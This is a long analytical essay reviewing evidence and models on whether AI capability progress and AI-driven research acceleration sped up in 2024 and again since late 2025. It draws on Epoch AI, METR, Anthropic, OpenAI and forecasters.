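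The best available estimate is a speed-up of about 9% for each point a model gains in score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold speed-up, which is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by about half, which is too little.

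The fourfold figure is probably too high, and research speeds up less than staff do, because it also needs compute. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became more useful to researchers. If the first 8 points raised output by only 30% and the last 8 provided the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the last 8 would have been worth 15%, right at the threshold. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

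Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of research much more than others. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost can fall by at most half. Progress would speed up for a while and then return to its old rate, leaving a one-time jump in the level of capability. Until it ended, a spurt could look just like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

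The gains could also be limited mostly to easily checked tasks, including many involved in improving algorithms. The loop could then sustain itself inside AI companies while the wider economy changed slowly.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from the pace of progress to how much faster researchers must be working. Her starting point is METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities progress had roughly doubled in pace by October 2026. If AI is responsible, she argues, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two:

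1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms. If AI has sped up only the algorithms, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. For example, if each source used to provide half of all progress, the algorithmic half would have to triple. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so labour must rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
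3. Several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. Keeping up the doubled pace now takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher ten assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

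The result depends heavily on the assumption in step 2. With a labour exponent of two thirds instead of one half, the result falls from between 4 and 9 to between about 3 and 5. With an exponent of one third, it rises to between 8 and 27. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but people may misjudge how much AI helps them. Thomas Kwa's calculation in METR's notes is more cautious. In July 2026 he argued that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per contributor plausibly meant that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity.

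Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her arithmetic also suggests why it might not. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate while ideas get harder to find, so the help from AI must keep increasing just to maintain the doubled pace. Doubling the pace once would change the slope of progress, but a self-sustaining acceleration would keep making it steeper.

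### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of this will transform society quickly. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from people's adoption of them. Adoption is slow because organisations, habits and laws have to change. Factory owners, for example, gained relatively little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them.

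This is a strong argument against expecting a benchmark jump to cause an equal jump in the economy. It is weaker against the feedback loop, because AI companies can adopt their own tools almost immediately. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

A different reason for doubt is that AI may not learn to choose good research problems. Anthropic considers it possible that more compute and data cannot produce this ability, in which case progress might stall until someone had a new idea. But it thinks a stall is unlikely, arguing that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks, which AI increasingly does well.

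Anthropic also asked models to suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Another copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and in 64% in April 2026. Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher's decision had left room for improvement, so the result shows that models are getting better at such decisions, but not that they have better judgement than researchers overall.

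Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, expects AI to be manageable in most respects, as earlier technologies were, but with a small risk of catastrophe. He proposes five tests for telling normal progress from a rupture:

- **Forecasts:** do simple scaling trends still predict performance, or do they fail abruptly in many fields?
- **Self-improvement:** do AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight?
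- **Governance:** do audits and incident reports still reduce harm, or does harm grow faster than oversight?
- **Resources:** do compute, energy and data still limit progress?
- **Absorption:** can labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years, or do changes overwhelm them within months?

The tests usefully cover more than capability, but they have no numerical thresholds, and the resource test could mislead. In Eth and Davidson's scenario, progress accelerates even though hardware is fixed, so someone who took scarce compute as a sign of normal progress would miss the change of regime.

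### Observations that would separate the positions

Many observations fit several of these views. A year of unusually fast progress, for instance, could be a growth spurt, the beginning of a self-sustaining acceleration or the result of extra spending. More specific outcomes would be better evidence:

| Observation | View it would support |
|---|---|
| One project suddenly gets far ahead, and no rival has a slightly weaker system | Yudkowsky's missing insight |
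| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Christiano's slow takeoff |
| Equal gains in capability take less and less time, although staff and compute have stopped growing | Self-sustaining feedback |
| Progress speeds up in easily checked tasks, then returns to its old rate | A growth spurt |
| Capability leaps, but most industries take decades to change | AI as a normal technology |

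The first two outcomes would come too late to help anyone prepare. The feedback loop is easier to study in advance, but developers keep adding staff and compute, so researchers can't tell from public scores alone how much of an acceleration would continue without those additions. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

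They also suggest an experiment in which a company randomly varies how much labour and compute each of its research teams gets. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, compute is probably a bottleneck, and automating the researchers would speed up progress much less than the simplest feedback models predict.

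## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

The dispute over whether AI progress is smooth began before anyone had a long record of general AI ability. Such records now exist, and the clearest break in them came in 2024, when both the ECI and METR's time horizon began to rise faster.

### The break in the ECI

Epoch AI looked for a break in the scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The public index starts in 2023, so Epoch relaxed its rules to include older models with few benchmark results. It then kept only the models that had set a new record, which left 17 models.

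They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, with no jump in level. They tried 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint, excluding those near the start and end of the period, and kept the one that gave the smallest squared error.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| ECI points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
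| Second rate divided by the first | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

At the new rate, the index gains as much in six and a half months as it used to in a year. The speed-up is much better established than its date, which could fall anywhere in a 17-month range. Only six of the 17 records came before the fitted break, and their gains varied widely in size. GPT-4 raised the record by about 7 points in March 2023, and the next record, almost a year later, added less than one point. The older scores are also imprecise. For example, GPT-3.5's 90% interval runs from 104 to 122.

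The version with a break has the lower BIC, 47.0 against 50.4, even though Epoch AI counted the date as an extra parameter. These figures imply that the break removes about 41% of the squared error, which corresponds to an F of about 10. Andrews's thresholds for a break date found by searching are 8.7 or 9.7 at the 5% level, depending on how much of the series is searched, and above 12 at the 1% level. The break therefore narrowly passes at the 5% level and fails at the 1% level, but these thresholds assume a far longer series than 17 points.

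Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 points, and the version with a break had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one or two AI models. Unlike Hansen's bootstrap, however, this resampling doesn't show how often a series with no break would produce an equally good fit.

The same method, applied to METR's time horizons, estimated a break in October 2024, with growth about 40% faster afterwards. The estimated breaks in both series fall in 2024, but they differ in month and size.

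### Eight curves and four metrics

A trend can also bend upwards gradually, and the first analysis did not compare the break with a smooth acceleration. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared eight curves:

| Curve | What it assumes about the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | It is constant |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning models and other models each have their own level and rate |
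| Line with at most one breakpoint | It changes once, if the BIC favours a change |
| Log-augmented line | It rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | It rises as a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | It becomes infinite on a particular date |

The researchers fitted each curve to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a coding benchmark.

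Flexible curves usually fit past data better, so the researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted data not used to fit it. For the ECI, they used expanding-window cross-validation. They fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later models, then added one more model to the fitting data and predicted again, until the data ran out. Their main measure, chosen in advance, was the typical error on models released in the six months after the fitting data ended.

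They repeated the comparison with four ways of preparing the data, and the main conclusions held in all four. One used only models that had set records, and another only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third filled in the days between records, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In an update with data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models gained 14 ECI points a year and the rest gained 6. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at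 the non-reasoning rate.

Separate lines probably did so well for two reasons. First, a curve with no jump has to treat those 4.7 points as part of the slope, and carries the wrong slope forward. Second, developers released both kinds of model side by side for several months. GPT-4.5 came out two months after o1 but scored 5 points lower, and a curve that uses only the date can't predict both scores.

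Several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well as the two lines on individual metrics, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact shape or rate of growth. The two lines also rely on hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to start a second line that September. So although they are the best description of what happened, they don't show that anyone could have predicted it.

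A single straight line best predicted scores on the WeirdML index. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The index has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the method could have missed a break.

The three metrics that sped up mostly test mathematics and programming, so they provide little evidence about work that needs judgement. WeirdML also tests programming, so if its linear trend is real, progress did not speed up in all kinds of programming.

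### How fast do time horizons double?

METR's original estimate was that time horizons doubled about every seven months. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the long-run figure stayed the same, but the recent one fell:

| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
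| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

These differences in doubling time produce even larger differences in annual growth. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year if it doubles every 196 days, 7 if it doubles every 131 days, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

Part of the revision came from the change in tasks rather than from new models. On the enlarged task set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so reflect a slightly different trend. But the new tasks did not create the speed-up, because the original tasks also gave a much shorter doubling time for models since 2024.

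Later estimates are similar. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives METR's doubling time for 26 models as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. METR added longer tasks in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or 110 days. The recent doubling time is therefore about three to four and a half months, depending on the tasks and the starting year.

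The choice of statistical model matters too, mostly for the newest and strongest AI models. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made every model's success curve too shallow. The mistake raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which exaggerated growth. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR's formula is also sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper, so predicted success fell to 50% at a shorter task length. Using other reasonable curves lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

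The small number of long tasks adds uncertainty. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The time estimates for the longest tasks are probably also too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's rough correction for this would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. But ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

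Errors this large for a single model have only a modest effect on the trend. From GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, the horizon doubled 6.5 times. Cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by 35% removes 0.6 of a doubling, which lengthens the average doubling time by about a tenth. The pace between those two models would fall back to one doubling every 196 days only if Opus 4.5's horizon were less than two hours, well below the 170 minutes at the bottom of its interval.

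Another possible explanation is the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. The best models crossed it between early 2023 and late 2024, the right time for a small gain in ability to look like a break. But the horizon kept growing quickly after that, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 for Opus 4.5 that November, doubling every 113 days. The ECI, which doesn't use human times, also sped up.

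### Why does the break precede the first reasoning models?

Epoch AI's best estimate for the date of the ECI break is 8 April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview and o1-mini. Even the end of the 90% interval is about three weeks before that release. If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it should not have begun before they were released.

The formula can account for part of the gap. In Epoch AI's September 2026 fit, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other line and rises nearly 8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, it meets the other line in early February 2024. A formula that allows no jump has to join the old trend to the new one, and the best-fitting place to join them will usually lie between that crossing point and the real jump. A sudden change in September 2024 could therefore produce an estimated break in April.

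However, models without reasoning seem to have sped up as well. According to the scores in Epoch AI's update, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It rose by 11 points over the following year, up to GPT-4.5, so the average of 6 points a year combines two very different rates.

GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that other developers spent a year catching up. Its score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. But the fast year is still a good reason to doubt that long written reasoning was the only cause. Developers were increasing reinforcement learning at about the same time, and they could have used more of it in models that still answered immediately. Epoch AI counts every new model from March 2025 as a reasoning model, so we can't use the later data to separate these causes.

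### Was reasoning a single wave?

A speed-up caused by one new technique may end when that technique stops improving. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data fitted this view at least as well as endless exponential growth. They modelled the time horizon as a product of two abilities:

h(t) = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × r(t))

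Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the ability that reasoning adds (zero for models without reasoning), and the γ values set how much each one matters. Both b and r follow S-curves over time, rising slowly, then quickly, and then leveling off. An S-curve is steepest at its inflection point, where it has reached half its final height.

A series of S-curves can look exponential for a long time. If three techniques arrive one after another, and each multiplies the horizon by ten over two years and then adds nothing, the horizon climbs almost in a straight line on a log axis for six years and then stops. An analyst who extends the line assumes that a fourth technique will arrive on time.

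Ge and colleagues estimated that base models had passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its inflection point in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, then levelled off. When they fitted a single S-curve to the whole series, the inflection point was already in the past, on 6 June 2025. A later version of the argument, *Position*, has a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

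The single S-curve had by far the smallest mean squared error on the existing data, at 27, compared with 204 for the product and 340 for METR's exponential. But this comparison favours the S-curve, because the researchers fitted it by minimising squared errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to logarithms. Errors in minutes give most of the weight to the latest models. Predicting double GPT-4's horizon of about 5 minutes gives an error of only 5 minutes, whereas a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 16 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

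METR's more basic objection to fitting S-curves is that their early part looks like an exponential. Until growth visibly slows, tiny differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Models released since then allow a better test, and the single curve, which fit the past data best, failed it almost immediately. The best models around the curve's inflection point had horizons of roughly 90 to 110 minutes, so its ceiling was about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. That estimate was too uncertain to settle the matter, but Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was above five hours.

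The product model's forecast held up longer. A doubling every seven months from GPT-5 in August 2025 gives a horizon of about 7 hours in July 2026, when the forecast was due to flatten. But by March 2026, METR's estimate for an early Claude Mythos Preview was already at least 16 hours, with an interval that began at 8.5 hours.

Over the summer, the ECI briefly seemed to support the forecast of a plateau. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it by the end of August, though the trend line had risen to 165. The timing closely matched the forecast. But Claude Opus 5, which scored 161.6 in late July, was still within the 90% range around the old trend, so chance explained the gap between records equally well.

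METR's later results don't fit a plateau. According to Faisal's account of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the exponential trend has not broken. Under the product model, each S-curve could at most double after its inflection point, so the horizon could grow less than fourfold after June 2026, from 7 hours to less than 28. A working week is about 40 hours. The new tasks make this comparison inexact, but the model implies that the horizon should have been levelling off by then, and it was still doubling every few months.

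Ge and colleagues presented their model to show that the exponential was fragile, not as a rigorous forecast, and they said that progress would plateau only if no further breakthrough arrived. The failed forecast therefore rules out their dates but not the general idea. Reasoning may have had much more room to improve than they estimated, or another source of improvement may have taken over in 2026. If analysts can add a new S-curve whenever growth continues, the idea fits any record of progress. They can use it to predict a slowdown only if they specify in advance how many waves there will be and when the last one will end.

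## Has progress sped up again since late 2025?

The ECI rose nearly twice as fast after the 2024 break. Several measures suggest another acceleration since late 2025, but estimates of its size vary, and other measures show none. Much of the evidence comes from internal data at Anthropic and OpenAI that outsiders can't check.

### A jump in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic introduced the AECI, which applies the ECI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. To look for an acceleration, the company fitted one straight line to only its own record-setting models before a breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

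In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic measured the same event by its distance from the old trend. A line through eight earlier models, up to Opus 4.6, rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview sits 5.8 points above that line, a discontinuity equal to about five months of progress at the earlier rate (5.8 ÷ 13.6 years).

A jump of that size could produce the slope ratios without any lasting change of pace. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview. At the old rate, the AECI would have risen 2.3 points in that time. The jump brings the total to 8.1 points, equivalent to 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old rate. If the breakpoint is at Opus 4.5, the same jump is spread over four and a half months and the ratio is smaller:

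| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio | Ratio from the jump alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes both earlier models were exactly on the old line. Its values are still close enough to the fitted ratios that in April nobody could tell whether the slope had changed or the level had jumped. Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

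The size of the jump was also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few were useful for estimating its score. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. However, the slope ratio stayed fairly stable when the company left out groups of benchmarks or models.

Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only 1.0 point above the old line, which is within the error. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, so one explanation is that Anthropic got a one-time gain from moving to a larger model. But Opus 4.7 arrived too soon to show whether Mythos Preview was helping researchers build better models.

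### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic's threshold for concern was AI doubling the pace of progress, and in April it gave four reasons for thinking this had not happened. The most direct evidence came from its interviews with the people behind the main advances, who said that the AI models of the time had given them little help. Anthropic kept the details of the advances confidential, so outsiders cannot check their accounts.

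The second reason is that a slope ending at Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI must have come from earlier, weaker models. Mythos Preview's own contribution would appear only in its successors.

Anthropic also doubted that progress would speed up as much as staff productivity, because research needs compute as well as people. It calculated that doubling overall progress would take roughly a fortyfold gain in productivity, ten times the fourfold gain that staff reported with Mythos Preview. Cotra later estimated that researchers would need to work about ten times faster in total, so the required speed-up depends heavily on how much compute limits research.

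Finally, Anthropic's staff made several early claims that the model had produced a major research result by itself. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

### Signs outside the AECI

Cybersecurity benchmarks offer a partial check on Anthropic's figures. An attacker must find a weakness in software and then build an exploit, a method of using the weakness to crash the program or take it over. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly tests of building exploits, into a single index, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. The jump was therefore not limited to Anthropic's internal benchmarks, at least in this field.

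In August 2026, Cunningham and Rush of METR looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries, such as newly disclosed software vulnerabilities. These records provide evidence from outside benchmarks, but they are hard to interpret. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities can rise because models have become better at finding them or because more people are running existing models on more code. Security researchers also usually give developers time to fix a flaw before publishing it, so a surge in discoveries may not appear in the public record until months later.

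### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

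METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty, because other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. After considering other evidence as well, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

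Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capability jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and then progressed at the old pace. Unreleased internal models score too high to fit that pattern. Including the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

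When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible explanation, according to METR, is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a measurement error. Another is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would distort comparisons across companies. The AECI is poorly suited to settling this because only a few shared tests and models connect Anthropic's internal scores to everyone else's.

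### How much of it was due to AI?

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought causes other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. These views are compatible with what Anthropic said in April, since AI's share could have grown over the year.

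The attribution is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Anthropic removed the reasoning behind the attribution from the public version, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. One of the Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation. Two of the eleven researchers quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

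Public evidence that AI helps Anthropic's staff is also disputed. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but the calculation assumes that a line of AI-written code is equal in quality and wordiness to a line from before 2025. If models write longer code for the same job, the real gain is smaller. Some colleagues at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

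METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, though Anthropic redacted this analysis too. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The largest reported break is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain, with Cunningham, fitted two joined lines to the losses of 13 models released since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token rose at a rate of about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

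The figure of 7.1 is imprecise. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend. The steep part also covers less than a year and only a few of the 13 models.

The ratio is large partly because the earlier slope is small. If the old rate had been 0.044 a year, the same recent progress would be a speed-up of about 3.5 times instead of 7. A mistake in the early data could have inflated the ratio this way, and Toby Ord's concern about the small test set and the change of tokenizer applies to those years. But the recent improvement does not depend on the early data. Mowshowitz points out that the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and dropped a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

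Anthropic published its own curve in December 2026. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but that the change was less clear than at OpenAI. The two companies' losses are not directly comparable, but the shapes of their curves are. OpenAI's loss had been almost flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling, which left less room for a sharp change in slope.

### Why didn't the capability indices break too?

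Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, changed slope when OpenAI's loss did, although one would expect finished models to improve much faster if base models suddenly did. In a note dated 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested a reason. Models differ in their base loss and in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering. A model can get much better at using extra tokens while its loss barely changes. The indices reflect both abilities because models can write as much as they need when they are tested.

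An index can keep rising at the same pace while the sources of its growth change. Suppose it rises by 15 points a year, 1 from better pretraining and 14 from better use of output tokens. If pretraining then improves seven times as fast, it contributes 7 points a year, and the index will keep rising by 15 only if the contribution from output tokens falls to 8.

As this example shows, the hypothesis requires progress in using output tokens to slow down at about the time that pretraining speeds up. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and compute to pretraining, or if the easiest gains from reinforcement learning had run out. But a close match between the two changes would be a coincidence. METR published the idea as a rough note, which had less review than its main research, and Techkoll describes it as a hypothesis.

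Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some independent evidence on how much progress comes from outside pretraining. It compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their ECI scores still rose over time, at 52% of the pace of the best open-weight models (interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar for code, web pages and other text. So for these models, roughly half of the progress came from something other than a better loss. The share was probably higher at OpenAI before 2026, since its models became much more capable while their loss hardly changed. Ivanov is unsure how far the result applies to closed models.

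A simpler possible explanation is that OpenAI sped up for months while catching up with Anthropic, which held the ECI record through the summer of 2026. The public frontier combines all developers, so this would not have raised it.

### Research taste

The industry indices provide little evidence about whether models are improving at research itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of research that it calls experimental taste, meaning how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results when someone else has chosen the problem. The tested model describes each experiment, and a second model, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so the benchmark measures ideas about what to try rather than programming skill.

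There are eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing pretraining data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, had at least two of them try each task under the same rules, and kept the best attempt as the baseline. They then calculated:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ hours the model needs to reach it

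A model that reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best of the 20 models in the study, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran the most careful statistical test of any break reported since late 2025. They searched for a break at an unknown date and used a bootstrap to set the significance threshold, as Boldea and Hall recommend. The estimated break date is 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and a break this strong would appear by chance less than one time in a thousand. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and has doubled every 3.0 months since, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months for the recent rate. The earlier rate is much less certain, with an interval from 6.6 to 54 months.

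But a second measure from the same runs, the performance multiplier, shows no significant break (p = 0.12). It compares the model's final result with the expert's, however long the model took, and has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

The two measures can diverge because scores level off as an attempt goes on. Suppose an expert gets 90% of their final score in the first 10 hours and the rest in the next 30. If a model's score after 40 hours improves from 90% to 100% of the expert's final score, its performance rises only a little. But its compute multiplier quadruples from 0.25 to 1, because it used to take 40 hours to match what the expert did in 10 and now matches what the expert did in 40. Models approaching expert level could therefore show a break in the compute multiplier while their scores improve at a constant rate.

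The compute multiplier also has a floor, since every run that ends below the score of the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn reduced this problem by comparing some models with GPT-4 or Opus 5.0 instead of the human expert, but any remaining effect would make early progress look too flat and the later rise too steep.

Even so, the models' behaviour changed. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved their result after 30 hours, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Older models often submitted one solution and then only adjusted its settings. If research is limited mainly by computing time, getting the same result with less computing time is a real gain, and the compute multiplier is the more relevant measure.

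Faster general progress also doesn't fully explain the break. The multiplier used to double with every 15.7-point gain on the ECI, but since GPT-5.2 it has doubled with every 4.6. If the ECI rose at a steady 15.5 points a year, that change alone would shorten the doubling time from about a year to three and a half months. Progress on a skill that matters for AI research could therefore have sped up sharply while the ECI kept rising at its old rate.

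The result may not extend to research as a whole, because the tasks are small and give fast, clear feedback. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, though neither drop was statistically significant. They also classified 540 submissions by originality and found no truly new component in any of them, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. Models' ability to predict how an experiment will turn out, a related skill, has improved gradually since GPT-4 Turbo. The break in TasteVal is good evidence that models now search known methods much more efficiently, but weak evidence that they have become more inventive.

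### Did each company speed up only once?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread that began in 2024, responds to METR's assessment with a different account of the last two years. In this account, the 2024 break was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the field, and Anthropic's models did not speed up at that time. Anthropic had its own break in late 2025, also of about a factor of two, which is visible even in the public ECI. If the whole industry had doubled its pace twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. On this view, Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI.

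An invented example shows how two separate speed-ups would look from outside. Company A goes from 8 points a year to 15 after year 1, and company B goes from 10 to 20 after year 2:

| Year | Company A | Company B | Frontier | Gain in the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98 | 100 | |
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 108 | 8 |
| 2 | 123 | 118 | 123 | 15 |
| 3 | 138 | 138 | 138 | 15 |
| 4 | 153 | 158 | 158 | 20 |
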